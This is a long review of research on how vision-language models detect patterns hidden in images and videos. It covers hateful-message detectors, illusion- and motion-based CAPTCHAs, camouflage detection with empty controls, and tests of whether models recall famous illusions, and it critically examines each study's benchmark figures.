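Qu and colleagues' best classifier caught 94.7% of the hateful test images, and 93.1% of the images it flagged were hateful. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless images, it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. On a real platform where one image in 10,000 hid a hateful message, a million uploads would produce about 95 correct flags and, if ordinary images triggered false alarms at the same rate, about 70,000 wrong ones. The rate for ordinary photographs could well be lower, but the test set doesn't contain any.

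The 93.8% may also overstate how well the classifier would detect unfamiliar messages. Each of the 62 messages appears in about 25 images on average, and the paper mentions only a four-to-one split of the data, not a separation by message. If the split was random, nearly every message in the test set also appeared in training, and the classifier could succeed by memorising 62 shapes. Qu and colleagues warn that the dataset may be too small for training and could lead to overfitting. Performance on unfamiliar messages matters because people trying to evade a filter can choose a new symbol or slogan.

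### Responses from platforms

Qu and colleagues write that they disclosed the weaknesses to the relevant platforms. They don't report any reply, and there appears to be no public response from Google, Microsoft or OpenAI.

Even with better detection, people would still have to make some decisions. ADL thinks that these images probably break existing rules against hate, but that platforms may have no explicit rule for them. Cauberghs asks how a reviewer can tell a deliberate message from pareidolia, the tendency to see meaningful shapes in random patterns. The Online Hate Prevention Institute suggests using imperfect detection tools to decide which images human moderators see first. That would suit a filter with many false alarms, because a wrong flag would take a few seconds of a reviewer's time instead of removing someone's picture.

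## Adaptive View Retrieval: a detector for hidden hateful messages

In July 2026, Chen and Soydaner published Adaptive View Retrieval, a detector that makes several processed versions of an image, compares them with pictures of known messages and learns how much weight to give each version. It doesn't rely on a single filter or a retrained CLIP. They tested it on the Hateful Illusion images and, unlike Qu and colleagues, measured how many false alarms the processed versions cause.

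### From seven versions to one decision

The method needs a library with a plain picture of every message it might have to recognise. The library holds slurs, hate symbols and harmless digits. The detector works in six steps.

1. A program keeps the original image and makes six more versions. One has stronger contrast, one shows edges and one is blurred. The other three come from an automatic division of the image into figure and background: a mask of the figure, the same mask with the two regions swapped, and the figure without its background.
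2. The program makes the same versions of each picture in the library.
3. CLIP's image encoder, with its weights frozen, turns every version into a vector.
4. A small trained component called the gate assigns a weight to each of the seven versions. The weights differ from image to image.
5. The detector compares the image with each message and retrieves the one with the highest weighted similarity.
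6. Another trained component, the calibration head, uses the weighted evidence to decide whether the image is harmful.

In simplified form, the score for message $m$ is

$$s_m = \sum_v g_v \cos(x_v, t_{m,v})$$

Here $x_v$ is the vector for version $v$ of the image, $t_{m,v}$ is the vector for the same version of the message's plain picture, and $g_v$ is the gate's weight for that version. The weights add up to 1.

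An invented example with two versions and two messages shows why the weights matter.

| | Gate's weight | Similarity to a hate symbol | Similarity to the digit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Blurred | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Weighted score | | 0.48 | 0.35 |

The original looks slightly more like the 8, but the blurred version looks much more like the symbol, so the detector retrieves the symbol. If the gate had given the original a weight of 0.95, the scores would have been 0.22 and 0.25, and the detector would have retrieved the 8.

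Training changes only the small components around CLIP. The loss has three terms: one for retrieving the right message, one for the decision about harm (weighted 0.5), and one that depends on how evenly the gate spreads its weights (weighted 0.01).

### Results on hateful messages and hidden digits

Chen and Soydaner divided the data by message, with 70% of the messages for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. They ran the experiment three times and report 58 errors on 1,170 test images. The detector missed 41 hateful images and raised 17 false alarms on images that hid a digit.

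Together with the reported rates, these counts imply 990 hateful images and 180 harmless ones. Flagging every image would have given an accuracy of 84.6% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The detector caught 95.9% of the hateful images and passed 90.6% of the harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy was 93.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points across the three runs.

The 90.6% figure is less certain than it looks. The 1,170 images are probably the total for all three runs, since 15% of the dataset would be fewer than 300. Each run would then have had about 60 harmless images, which could show just two digits, each in 30 scenes. With small changes to the training settings, the share of harmless images passed ranged from 84.4% to 91.1%, equivalent to 28 and 16 false alarms respectively.

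Chen and Soydaner also tested simpler versions of the method.

| Version | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Seven versions, learned weights | 93.2 |
| Seven versions, equal weights | 89.1 |
| Gate fixed on the original image | 82.6 |
| Trained on the original image alone | 79.5 |
| Fixed filters without training | about 60 at most |
| Full method, trained only to retrieve messages | 47.8 |

Some of the fixed filters caught more hateful images than the original view did, but they also flagged more harmless ones. This supports the earlier suspicion that a filter can raise detections partly by making a model flag more images of both kinds. These tests used a different system from GPT-4o, so they don't show whether this also helps explain why GPT-4o's detections rose to 70% after blurring and contrast equalisation.

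In the version in the last row, the calibration head had no training in telling harmful from harmless, so its decisions were close to random. The 47.8% is therefore not evidence that retrieval works badly. A simpler rule that flags an image if the retrieved message is on a list of hateful ones might have done much better.

### Faint messages and the choice of version

In a separate breakdown of the hateful images, the detector caught 99.4% of the words and 96.4% of the symbols. Both figures are above the overall 95.9%, so the breakdown must use a somewhat different selection or way of averaging. Faint symbols were the hardest, at 90.3%, compared with 98.9% for faint words. On a hard subset of the faint hateful images and all the digits, balanced accuracy was 92.6%, only slightly lower than on the full test set.

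The gate gives more weight to the blurred version when the message is faint, whether it is a word or a symbol. When the message is clearer, the gate gives more weight to the figure-ground versions, especially for symbols. This makes sense because a program can cut a bold symbol out of a scene fairly cleanly, but a faint one may have no edge to follow.

The figure-ground versions work poorly on textured clothing, snow and cluttered backgrounds. In one example of a missed symbol, the figure-ground division produced a noisy mask. Contrast enhancement and blurring both revealed the rough layout, but not clearly enough to distinguish the symbol from a digit. The gate gave the most weight to the blurred version, and the detector retrieved a digit and passed the image as harmless.

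Chen and Soydaner's results give only modest support to their claim that weights that vary by image are "the core requirement of the task". A plain average of the seven versions reached 89.1%, so most of the improvement over the original image came from having more versions to compare. The learned weights added 4.1 points, not much more than the standard deviation across runs. They probably help, but three runs are too few to say by how much.

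### What CLIP keeps from the original image

The 79.5% for the original image alone is the most informative result about machine vision. This version of the detector used only the vectors that unmodified CLIP computes from that image, and it still did far better than the 50% expected from guessing. So those vectors must contain some information about the hidden pattern, unless the hateful and harmless images differ in some other way.

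The positions of images in Qu and colleagues' map of CLIP's vectors depended mostly on the scene. The 79.5% result suggests that the vectors also contain some information about the message, even in a version of CLIP with a coarse 7 by 7 grid of patches, and that a little training is enough to use it.

Using this information may not require reading the message, however. A hidden word is a row of letters and a hidden digit is a single shape, so a detector could separate many hateful images from harmless ones by that difference alone. Qu and colleagues, whose harmless images included words and objects as well as digits, got only 62.2% when they added a classification layer to frozen CLIP. The two studies also differ in other ways, but one would expect a lower score if part of the 79.5% came from telling rows of letters from single digits.

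The generator's settings could have provided another clue. Qu and colleagues used a guidance strength of 0.9 for words and 1.1 for symbols. If they used a different strength for digits, the scenes might look slightly different, and a detector could use that difference. Matching the harmless and hateful messages in length and style, and hiding them at the same strength, would remove both clues.

Despite these doubts, the result agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that Qwen3.5-9B's encoder registered the presence of hidden text far better than the identity of its characters. The result is good evidence that CLIP doesn't discard hidden patterns entirely, but weak evidence that it preserves enough to identify them.

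### Digits, clothes and animals

Chen and Soydaner applied the same method to the hidden digits, clothes and animals of *Illusory VQA*. Here the detector has to name the hidden item, so a list of known items is a natural part of the task.

| Method | Digits | Clothes | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive View Retrieval | 96.0 | 85.5 | 97.6 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 91.8 | 83.9 | 94.4 |
| People | 96.7 | 74.6 | 93.0 |

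The gains over fine-tuned CLIP are 4.2 points on digits, 3.2 on animals and 1.6 on clothes. The gain on clothes amounts to only about 20 images if the test used the full set of 1,267. Still, changing the views was at least as effective as retraining the encoder, which fits the earlier finding that blurring and fine-tuning solve much the same problem.

According to the paper's text, the method is more accurate than people on all three sets, but it scored slightly below them on digits. Its leads over people on clothes and animals are open to the same doubts as fine-tuned CLIP's, because both methods are compared with the same human scores.

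Chen and Soydaner report accuracies for "illusion images", which may mean that they left out the pictures with nothing hidden in them. The published scores for fine-tuned CLIP include those pictures. If the new scores do not, the two sets are not quite comparable, and the results don't measure whether the method can recognise that a picture has nothing hidden in it.

### HC-Bench and seven chances to answer

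Chen and Soydaner tested the seven versions on HC-Bench without the rest of the detector. They showed each version to Qwen2-VL-2B, a small VLM, and counted an image as solved if the model gave an acceptable answer for any transformed version.

| Input | Objects | Text | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 28.6 | 5.4 | 17.0 |
| Copy with a longer side of 64 pixels | 0.0 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Any of the processed versions | 100 | 96.4 | 98.2 |

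A deployed system would not know which of several conflicting answers was right. The 98.2% is therefore an upper limit on what it could achieve by choosing among them, and does not measure how well the gate would choose.

The score may also be too high for a more basic reason. Chen and Soydaner say they followed the procedure of Li and colleagues, which includes a yes-or-no follow-up question that names the hidden item. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 40% of such questions regardless of the image. If its answers to seven versions of an image are independent, it will say "yes" at least once for 97% of the images.

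It is unclear whether this happened, but the score on the original, unprocessed images gives some reason to suspect it. Qwen2-VL-2B got 16 of the 56 hidden objects right, whereas Li and colleagues reported only 2 of 56 for the larger Qwen2-VL-7B. The smaller model is unlikely to have better vision. More lenient marking or a greater tendency to say "yes" seems a more plausible explanation, and asking about objects that are not in the images would reveal such a tendency.

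Chen and Soydaner suggest that shrinking failed because a copy 64 pixels long gives the smaller model too little information. That is possible, but Qwen2-VL-7B scored 96.43% on objects with shrunken copies in the original study, so a drop to zero within the same family of models is surprisingly large. The original study may have tried several sizes for each image, which would explain part of the difference. These results are a good reason to check any shrinking procedure on the model that will use it, but they don't establish that seven versions are 95 points better than one small copy.

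### Use on a platform

Chen and Soydaner held the test messages out of training, but the detector can retrieve only what is in its library, so the library had to contain a plain picture of each held-out message during the test. The experiment resembles a situation in which a moderator adds a newly discovered slur to the library and wants the detector to find it without retraining. The high score suggests that this could work, which is an advantage over a classifier that needs new training images for every message. It doesn't show that the detector would find a slogan that isn't in the library.

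For symbols, the training and test messages may overlap. The dataset's 39 pictures of symbols represent only 18 kinds, so one drawing of a swastika could be in the training set and another in the test set. Chen and Soydaner acknowledge that performance drops when they hold out whole families of symbols.

The harmless images are a bigger problem, because every one of them hides a digit. The detector never has to distinguish a slur from a harmless word, so it could catch nearly all the hidden slurs by treating any row of letters as hateful. It could then raise a false alarm on a scene that hides a shop's name or "HAPPY BIRTHDAY". That shortcut might be one reason it caught more words than symbols. The words and objects that Qu and colleagues hid as harmless examples would make a much better test.

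The data include no ordinary photographs. The retrieval step always returns a closest message, even when an image hides nothing, so only the calibration head can reject a meaningless match. The head's only harmless training examples were images with hidden digits, so its behaviour on ordinary photographs is unknown. A platform would need to know this first, because nearly all of its uploads are pictures with nothing hidden.

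The images also share one generation process and the same 30 scene descriptions. Splitting the data by message puts the same kinds of forest and desert in both the training and test sets, so the gate may have learned which version works best for each scene. Blurring and edge detection are not tied to a particular generator, so the method is less likely to fail on new images than ControlTrace, the network that predicts the guiding image. But the gate and the head could still depend on the style of the training images, and neither of the other two benchmarks tests the hate detector itself on images from other sources.

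Chen and Soydaner recommend the method as an aid to human reviewers, who can see which version of the image the gate favoured and which message the detector retrieved. A reviewer shown the blurred version next to the suspected symbol can quickly check whether they match. By the paper's measure, the retrieved message matched the correct category in 89.3% of cases. The detector was right about harm more often than that, so it sometimes correctly flags an image but retrieves a message from the wrong category.

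## Hidden patterns as tests to tell people from bots

To keep out bots, a website can exploit the same weakness that lets hateful images past a moderation system. Several teams have built CAPTCHAs from hidden patterns. CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", and a visitor typically has to pass one before opening an account or buying a ticket.

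### What a CAPTCHA must do

People should pass a CAPTCHA quickly, preferably on the first attempt. Programs should almost always fail, because a bot can keep trying. A bot that passes 10% of the time has a 65% chance of getting through within ten attempts. New items must also be easy to make and come with known answers, since an attacker could collect the answers to a fixed set.

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026; not the ControlTrace team) describes an arms race in which programs learned to read distorted text, then recognise objects in grids of photographs, then solve puzzles with rules. In the paper's tests, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 passed an animal-selection puzzle every time and a bingo-like puzzle 80% to 90% of the time. Programs still have trouble with other puzzles. *HLL* (2026) tested eight agents on interactive CAPTCHAs and found that their success varied sharply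 by CAPTCHA type and fell on cluttered webpages.

### IllusionCAPTCHA

*IllusionCAPTCHA* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2025) hides a short word such as "sun", or a well-known character or place such as the Eiffel Tower, in a generated scene. Its program uses a ControlNet-based generator to make 50 versions of each image at a single guidance strength. It keeps the version least similar to the plain picture of the hidden item, on the theory that bots will find it hardest.

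The least similar version may be hard for people too. In a check with ten images, ten participants identified 83% of the hidden words and 88% of the hidden pictures. A website that generated such images automatically would therefore show visitors some they couldn't solve, unless someone checked the images first.

The visitor chooses among four answers. One names the hidden content, and another repeats the scene description given to the generator. The remaining two describe the scene in more detail, such as a vast forest full of birds, without mentioning the hidden content. Ding and colleagues wrote these lures because models tend to describe images at length and to describe what is obvious. The question also asks for the "true and detailed" answer. They intend this wording to give people a hint and to push models further towards the lures.

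Neither GPT-4o nor a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro named the hidden content of any of the 30 test images, with or without a prompt to reason step by step. The marking was strict, so a model had to name the particular bridge, for example, not just say "bridge". When given the four answers to choose from, both models picked the expected lure every time, including on a second attempt.

Thirty images are too few to show that the true pass rate is zero. A model that passes 5% of the time would still fail all 30 about one time in five. A bot that chose answers at random would pass 25% of the time, so the models scored zero partly because they tended to choose the lures.

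### Pass rates for people

Twenty-three people tried IllusionCAPTCHA. Ding and colleagues also asked 23 people to solve ordinary CAPTCHAs, with one minute for each attempt. The table shows the percentage who passed at each attempt.

| | First | Second | Third | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IllusionCAPTCHA | 86.95 | 8.69 | 0 | 4.34 |
| Image CAPTCHAs | 30.43 | 56.52 | 4.34 | 8.69 |
| Reasoning CAPTCHAs | 21.73 | 43.47 | 21.73 | 13.04 |
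| Average of text, image and reasoning | 33.33 | 46.37 | 11.59 | 8.69 |

Twenty of the 23 people passed IllusionCAPTCHA on the first attempt. Participants failed mainly because they couldn't name a television character they recognised. Ding and colleagues found that recognition also varied with country and age, and suggest using everyday subjects such as fruit and landscapes instead.

GPT-4o solved 40% of the image CAPTCHAs in the same study, so these ordinary tests hardly separated it from people. But the human scores on them look unusually low. Participants worked from images copied into a questionnaire, and a photo grid can require several correct choices, while IllusionCAPTCHA requires one. On Open CaptchaWorld, a collection of 20 types of CAPTCHA, people reportedly pass 93.3% of the time. IllusionCAPTCHA may well be easier for people than the tests it would replace, but its lead of 54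 percentage points probably exaggerates the difference.

The human pass rate also limits how strict a website could make the test. Requiring four correct answers in a row would cut a random guesser's chance of passing from 25% to 0.4%. If people had an independent 87% chance of passing each round, only 57% would pass all four.

### Shapes that appear only in motion

A designer can also hide a shape in a video so that no single frame contains it. The example below shows three frames of a row of twelve dots. The middle four dots belong to the hidden shape.

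| | Ground | Figure | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | ■ □ □ ■ | □ ■ ■ □ | □ □ ■ ■ |
| Frame 2 | ■ ■ □ □ | ■ ■ □ □ | ■ □ □ ■ |
| Frame 3 | □ ■ ■ □ | ■ □ □ ■ | ■ ■ □ □ |

Each region has two dark dots and two light ones in every frame, so brightness and texture don't reveal the figure. From one frame to the next, the background pattern moves one place to the right, with new dots entering on the left, while the figure's pattern moves one place to the left. A viewer who groups the dots by direction of motion sees a figure four dots wide.

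Psychologists call this grouping principle "common fate", and people apply it to dots they have never seen before. Blurring or shrinking a frame reveals many patterns hidden in scenes, but it would only turn these dots grey.

### SpookyBench

Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues used this principle in *Time Blindness* (2025) to make SpookyBench, a set of 451 videos of black and white noise. The noise hides words in 210 videos and single objects in 184. In both kinds, the noise inside the hidden shape moves one way and the noise outside it moves the other. The remaining 57 videos hide filmed scenes, such as a person playing basketball, by moving the noise in some parts of the picture and keeping it still elsewhere.

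Six people identified 98.9% of the words, 98.2% of the objects and 94.3% of the scenes. All 29 models in the results table, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, scored 0%. The prompts told the models that the content was visible only through changes over time. Some models replied with timestamps or repeated the question, and the Qwen models kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup".

A video model may receive only a sample of the frames, so the team also varied the frame rate. Three people scored 95.6% at 30 frames per second, 59.4% at 10, 12.8% at 5 and 0% at 1. Four models scored 0% at every rate. Missing frames are therefore a less likely explanation for the models' failure, although a model's own software may have dropped more frames.

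Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the architecture of these models prevents them from using motion. Their main evidence is that training didn't help. Two VLMs still scored 0% after training on up to 1,100 videos. Two other vision networks, trained only to tell videos with a hidden shape from videos of plain noise, stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The second experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the networks did little better on their training videos. When trained on just 100 videos, they still classified only about 52% of those correctly after 80 passes. Large networks can usually memorise a set that small, so something may have been wrong with the input or the training. The networks received clips of 256 by 256 pixels, while the original videos measure 960 by 540. If the team shrank the videos to fit, each new pixel would average about eight original ones.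 The dots are only one to three pixels wide, so much of the moving pattern would have disappeared before it reached the network.

### A motion model from 1998

Some programs can find shapes in moving dots. *Object segmentation from common fate* (Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge, 2024) tested a model that two neuroscientists published in 1998 to explain how cells in one area of the brain respond to motion. The model's filters work directly on the pixels of several frames, and each responds to a particular direction and speed. The paper compared the model with 40 modern optical-flow networks, which estimate how each part of a picture moves by matching features between two frames.

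The researchers attached the same kind of small network to each of the 41 models to mark the moving object, trained it on realistic videos and then tested it on random dots. The score was the area shared by the marked shape and the true one, divided by the total area the two cover. The 1998 model scored 0.60 on the dots, and the best optical-flow network scored 0.38. The network with the highest score on the realistic videos, 0.91, scored 0.09 on the dots.

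In another test, 12 people watched moving dots for a second and then chose which of two shapes they had seen. Only the 1998 model did as well as the people. *GenMatter* (2026) reports a similar failure in another modern network that relies on motion. That network's answers on 27 dot videos were almost uncorrelated with human judgments.

These results fit the view that VLMs lack a suitable way to extract motion, but not the broader idea that only people can see such shapes. They are also a warning to CAPTCHA designers, because an attacker isn't limited to an unmodified VLM.

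### MVCAP-Bench

*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the principle into MVCAP-Bench, a CAPTCHA with 600 items. Each item is a three-second looping video on a webpage with six possible answers. A third of the videos hide a string of four characters, a third hide a rotating object such as a car, and a third show a human action as a few points of light that move with the body. Other moving dots fill the background.

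Thirty people took a sample of 60 items and scored 99.6%. The models worked as agents that viewed the page through screenshots and clicked on an answer. A second version of the test uses the same videos without the background dots. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the ten models.

| | Strings | Objects | Actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
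| GPT-5.4 | 17.0 | 16.5 | 17.0 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 13.8 |
| People, no background dots | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4, no background dots | 96.5 | 66.5 | 22.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no background dots | 99.0 | 75.5 | 29.5 | 68.0 |
| Guessing | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The paper gives 16.8% as the best score of any agent, but this covers only one way of connecting a model to the browser. GPT-5.4 scored 20.8% with OpenAI's own computer-use tools, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 20.9% when Zhang and colleagues removed the browser and gave the models ten frames per second directly. Both scores are slightly better than expected from guessing on 600 items, but far below the human score.

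Seven of the ten browser agents scored exactly 13.5% on the strings, which would be unlikely if they had guessed independently. Most of them probably chose the same option, perhaps the first, whenever they couldn't see an answer.

The version without background dots shows that the models could operate the page and understand the question. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the moving background causes most of the difficulty, which is clearly true of the strings. But without the background, the remaining dots fill the shapes of the letters, so the letters can be read from a single frame without using motion. A score of 99% on these videos is therefore not evidence that the model can use motion.

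The actions are a better test of whether models can interpret motion, since a few points of light in a still frame reveal little about what a body is doing. Nothing hid those points, yet no browser agent scored above 29.5%, and the best score without the browser was 33.2%. The models apparently have trouble interpreting movement even when they don't have to separate it from a background.

The way the models received the videos may explain part of the gap. In SpookyBench, people scored 59.4% at ten frames per second and 0% at one. An agent that takes an occasional screenshot gets only separate frames, and a person would probably fail with those too. This doesn't matter to a website that only wants to stop today's agents, but an agent that captures the screen more often might do better.

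### How strong the barrier is

A CAPTCHA is weak if simple image processing lets programs solve it about as well as people do. Images like those in IllusionCAPTCHA have this weakness, because blurring or shrinking already helps many models find patterns hidden in scenes. Ding and colleagues tested models only on the original images. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of ways to protect visual content, also points out that they used only unmodified commercial models. Lures written for such models may not work on one that an attacker has adapted to the CAPTCHA's design.

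Motion protects hidden patterns better against blurring, but other processing can expose them. When Upadhyay and colleagues used conventional software to make the outlines of the moving regions visible, GPT-4o's score on SpookyBench rose from 0% to 59.10%. It named 83.33% of the objects and 56.19% of the words, but only 3.51% of the filmed scenes, where the outlines were fragmented. These results don't show how well the same processing would work on the objects and actions in MVCAP-Bench.

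Liu and colleagues included a partial test of an informed attacker. Six of their 27 types of puzzle hide something in moving noise. The best agent, GPT-5.2, passed 5.9% of puzzles overall and none of those six types. They also gave Gemini 3 Flash a written hint for each type, which another model had prepared from the puzzle's program code. Its overall score rose only from 3.2% to 6.4%, but on one puzzle that requires timed clicks on red dots, it rose from 15% to 100%. The hints barely helped with the noise puzzles. But the agent had no new image-processing tools, so the test is weak evidence of how well an attacker who builds some would do.

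Such a barrier can still be useful for a time if getting past it costs more than the access is worth. GPT-5.2's attempts cost about $3,122 for 135 puzzles, or $23 each, but it is an expensive general-purpose agent, and a specialised program could be far cheaper to run. According to *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, designs of this kind have undergone only laboratory or external tests and are not in operation.

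### People who may be shut out

A website can't distinguish a person who can't see the pattern from a bot. A CAPTCHA made of coloured dots, like those in an Ishihara plate, would reject many people with colour blindness. Patterns hidden in scenes don't have to depend on colour, and slightly blurred vision might even make them easier to find. Moving dots a few pixels wide are likely to be much harder for someone with poor sight. Tangemann and colleagues excluded one of their 13 participants because of insufficient visual acuity, which is reasonable in a study of normal vision, but a public website can't exclude people for poor sight.

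High average scores can also hide differences between groups. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people with a background in computer science passed 98.8% of the puzzles and took about 31 seconds each. Eight people without that background passed 85.2%, and the one aged between 80 and 90 passed 66.7%. One person is too few to measure the effect of age, and the scores cover all 27 types of puzzle. Still, the results suggest that the general public would pass fewer than 98.8%. Each puzzle made of moving noise is also a download of about 3 to 9 megabytes, which could be a problem on a slow connection.

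Blind visitors need a version of the test that doesn't depend on sight. A written description for screen readers would also give bots the answer. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) instead applies the idea to sound and compares its design with seven widely used audio CAPTCHAs. An audio version has to be as hard for programs as the visual one, because a bot can choose whichever is easier.

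## Camouflaged animals and images with nothing hidden

A model that always answers "yes, something is hidden" gets a perfect score if every test image hides something. The invented counts below compare it with two less extreme models, each shown 100 images with a hidden pattern and 100 without one.

| Model | "Yes" with a pattern (hits) | "Yes" without a pattern (false alarms) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
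|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Eager | 90 | 60 | 65 |
| Cautious | 70 | 5 | 82.5 |

A test that used only images with hidden patterns would rank these models in exactly the wrong order. Most hidden-pattern collections have no images with nothing hidden, but recent studies of camouflaged animals and classic illusions include some.

### How camouflage differs from a hidden pattern

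A camouflaged animal, such as a moth on bark, is a separate object that resembles its background, whereas in a hidden-pattern image the objects in the scene form the word or shape. Because of this difference, blurring reveals many hidden words but would tend to hide an animal with about the same average colour as its background, so a viewer has to find the animal by details such as an eye or the edge of a leg. A model's score on camouflage is therefore a poor predictor of its score on hidden patterns, but false alarms are a problem in both tasks.

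### Detecting an animal or abstaining

The standard collections of camouflage photographs have an animal in every image. For *CFCamo*, Li, Yoshie and Ieiri (2026) made an empty copy of each of 2,352 test photographs, using an image-editing model to replace the animal with plausible background. The model being tested must either draw a box around a camouflaged object or state that there is none.

The table shows results in per cent for the largest of the three test sets, which has 2,026 pairs. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model draws a box on the original and abstains on the empty copy.

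| Model | Box on original | Abstains on empty copy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no further training | 73.9 | 88.7 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after 1,000 worked examples | 54.0 | 96.0 | 50.4 |
| Seg-R1-7B, an earlier camouflage detector | 81.2 | 62.1 | 48.5 |
| CFCamo, all weights trained | 92.3 | 95.3 | 87.7 |
| CFCamo, small set of added weights | 94.0 | 94.2 | 88.2 |
| The same, without empty copies in the main training stage | 99.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

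The last row is a real model that almost always outputs "yes". On the standard test, where every image contains an animal and the prompt states that it does, this model outlined the animals as well as the version in the row above. It scored 0.879 for how closely the outlines match, where 1 is perfect, and the other version scored 0.875, so the standard test would rank a nearly useless detector slightly higher.

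CFCamo avoids this by rewarding the model for its answers to both images in a pair. Let $D_o$ and $D_e$ be 1 if the model draws a box on the original and on the empty copy, and 0 otherwise. $A_o$ and $A_e$ record in the same way whether it abstains. The main part of the reward is

$$D_o - D_e + 2(A_e - A_o) + D_o A_e$$

Two correct answers earn 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 points. Always drawing a box or always abstaining earns 0. Other parts of the reward encourage accurate outlines and the right output format.

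Worked examples alone did much less. Li and colleagues used 1,000 examples each time and varied the ratio of "box" to "abstain" examples from 3:1 to 1:3. On a set of 250 pairs, the share of originals for which the model gave a box fell from 90.4% to 16.4%, while abstention on the empty copies rose from 49.2% to 100%. The examples had mainly changed how readily the model gave a box rather than abstaining. Pair accuracy peaked at 59.2%, slightly below the untrained model's 60.8%.

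There are two reasons to be careful with CFCamo's own scores. First, a box counts as a detection wherever it is, so even a box around a rock in an original photograph would count. Second, only the empty copies contain edits, and the same editing model made them for training and testing, so CFCamo could have learned to notice traces of the editing instead of the absence of an animal. Replacing a patch of plain background in each original would remove that clue, and testing on unedited photographs without animals would show whether the false-alarm rate stays low.

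### Measuring how well an animal is hidden

*SeamCam* (Monsefi, Meyarian and colleagues, 2026) measures how difficult an image is instead of how reliable a model is. Its score uses existing vision software and the animal's true outline.

1. A detector receives the name of the animal and proposes boxes that might contain it. The program keeps up to seven.
2. A second model traces the outline of whatever is in each box.
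3. The program tries every combination of these outlines, at most 127, and finds the one that best matches the true outline. The match is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.
4. The SeamCam score is 1 minus that best match.

Suppose an animal covers 1,000 pixels, and the best combination includes 800 of them plus 200 pixels of background. The match is 800/1,200, or 0.67, and the SeamCam score is 0.33. If the detector finds nothing, the score is 1.

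Monsefi and colleagues compared the score with human judgment by asking 94 people which photograph in each pair had the better-camouflaged animal. SeamCam's ranking matched the majority's choice on 78.82% of 2,290 usable pairs. An earlier measure, which compares the animal's appearance with the background's, matched it on about 54%, barely better than guessing. Replacing SeamCam's detector or outlining model changed its agreement by less than two percentage points. However, the human judgments were impressions of difficulty. The researchers did not measure how long people took to find the animals or how often they missed them.

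SeamCam can't measure false alarms, because it needs an animal in the image and chooses the best combination of boxes, ignoring any in the wrong place. A similar score would be useful for hidden patterns, because the strength of the guiding image only roughly indicates how visible a pattern is. But the score would need a detector that already finds a good share of the patterns. If the detector missed nearly all of them, almost every pattern would be rated as perfectly hidden.

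### Illusions that aren't there

A model that has read about a famous illusion may give the textbook answer without examining the picture. To test this, Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, paired ten illusions with look-alikes that contain no illusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In the look-alike, one line really is much longer. Another look-alike replaces the ambiguous duck-rabbit drawing with an ordinary duck. Ullman also used plain control images for nearly all the illusions to check that the models could answer the basic question.

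GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro recognised most of the real illusions but also treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. They even described some of the controls as illusions, such as a simple picture of two blocks with different brightness. When the prompt began "In the following visual illusion", the three models reported an illusion in all or nearly all the look-alikes. Five weaker models did poorly on the whole set.

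These results date from December 2024 and cover eight models, with only ten images of each kind, so they are weak evidence about current systems. The effect of the prompt is still a reason for caution with hidden-pattern tests, because many of them use prompts stating that something is hidden.

### VI-Probe and the textbook answer

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VI-Probe, a larger test with 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation. In one original image, two circles are the same size, but the circles around them make them look different. In the altered images, the two circles differ in size by varying amounts. Control versions leave out the surrounding circles. Each image comes with two opposite questions, such as whether the circles are the same size and whether they are different sizes. A model must answer both correctly, so random guessing would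 score 25%.

| Accuracy (%) | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Control, original | Control, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.2 | 17.8 | 91.7 | 23.8 |

GPT-5 did very well on the originals, but it kept giving the textbook answer after the images were altered to make that answer false. Difficulty in seeing small differences explains only part of this, because GPT-5's accuracy fell by 44 points between the original and altered controls, compared with 87 points when the illusion was present. Sun and colleagues infer that the model's memory of the famous figure overrode what it saw. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the drop was larger on the controls than on the illusions, so weak vision is enough to explain it.

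GPT-5's accuracy on the controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the alteration became stronger. This result is harder to interpret, because a bigger difference should be easier to see.

The supplement to *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* reports a test in which the prompt told models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only by "direct visual perception". On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy on altered images rose from 1.98% to 65.95%, but its accuracy on originals fell from 98.35% to 14.05%. Sun and colleagues describe this as a switch from memory to vision, but GPT-5 may have switched from answering a question about facts to answering one about appearances. A person who followed the same instruction literally might well report that the equal circles look different. GPT-5 still got 100% of the original controls right, which fits this explanation because equal circles also look equal in those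 images.

### Asking what is there and how it looks

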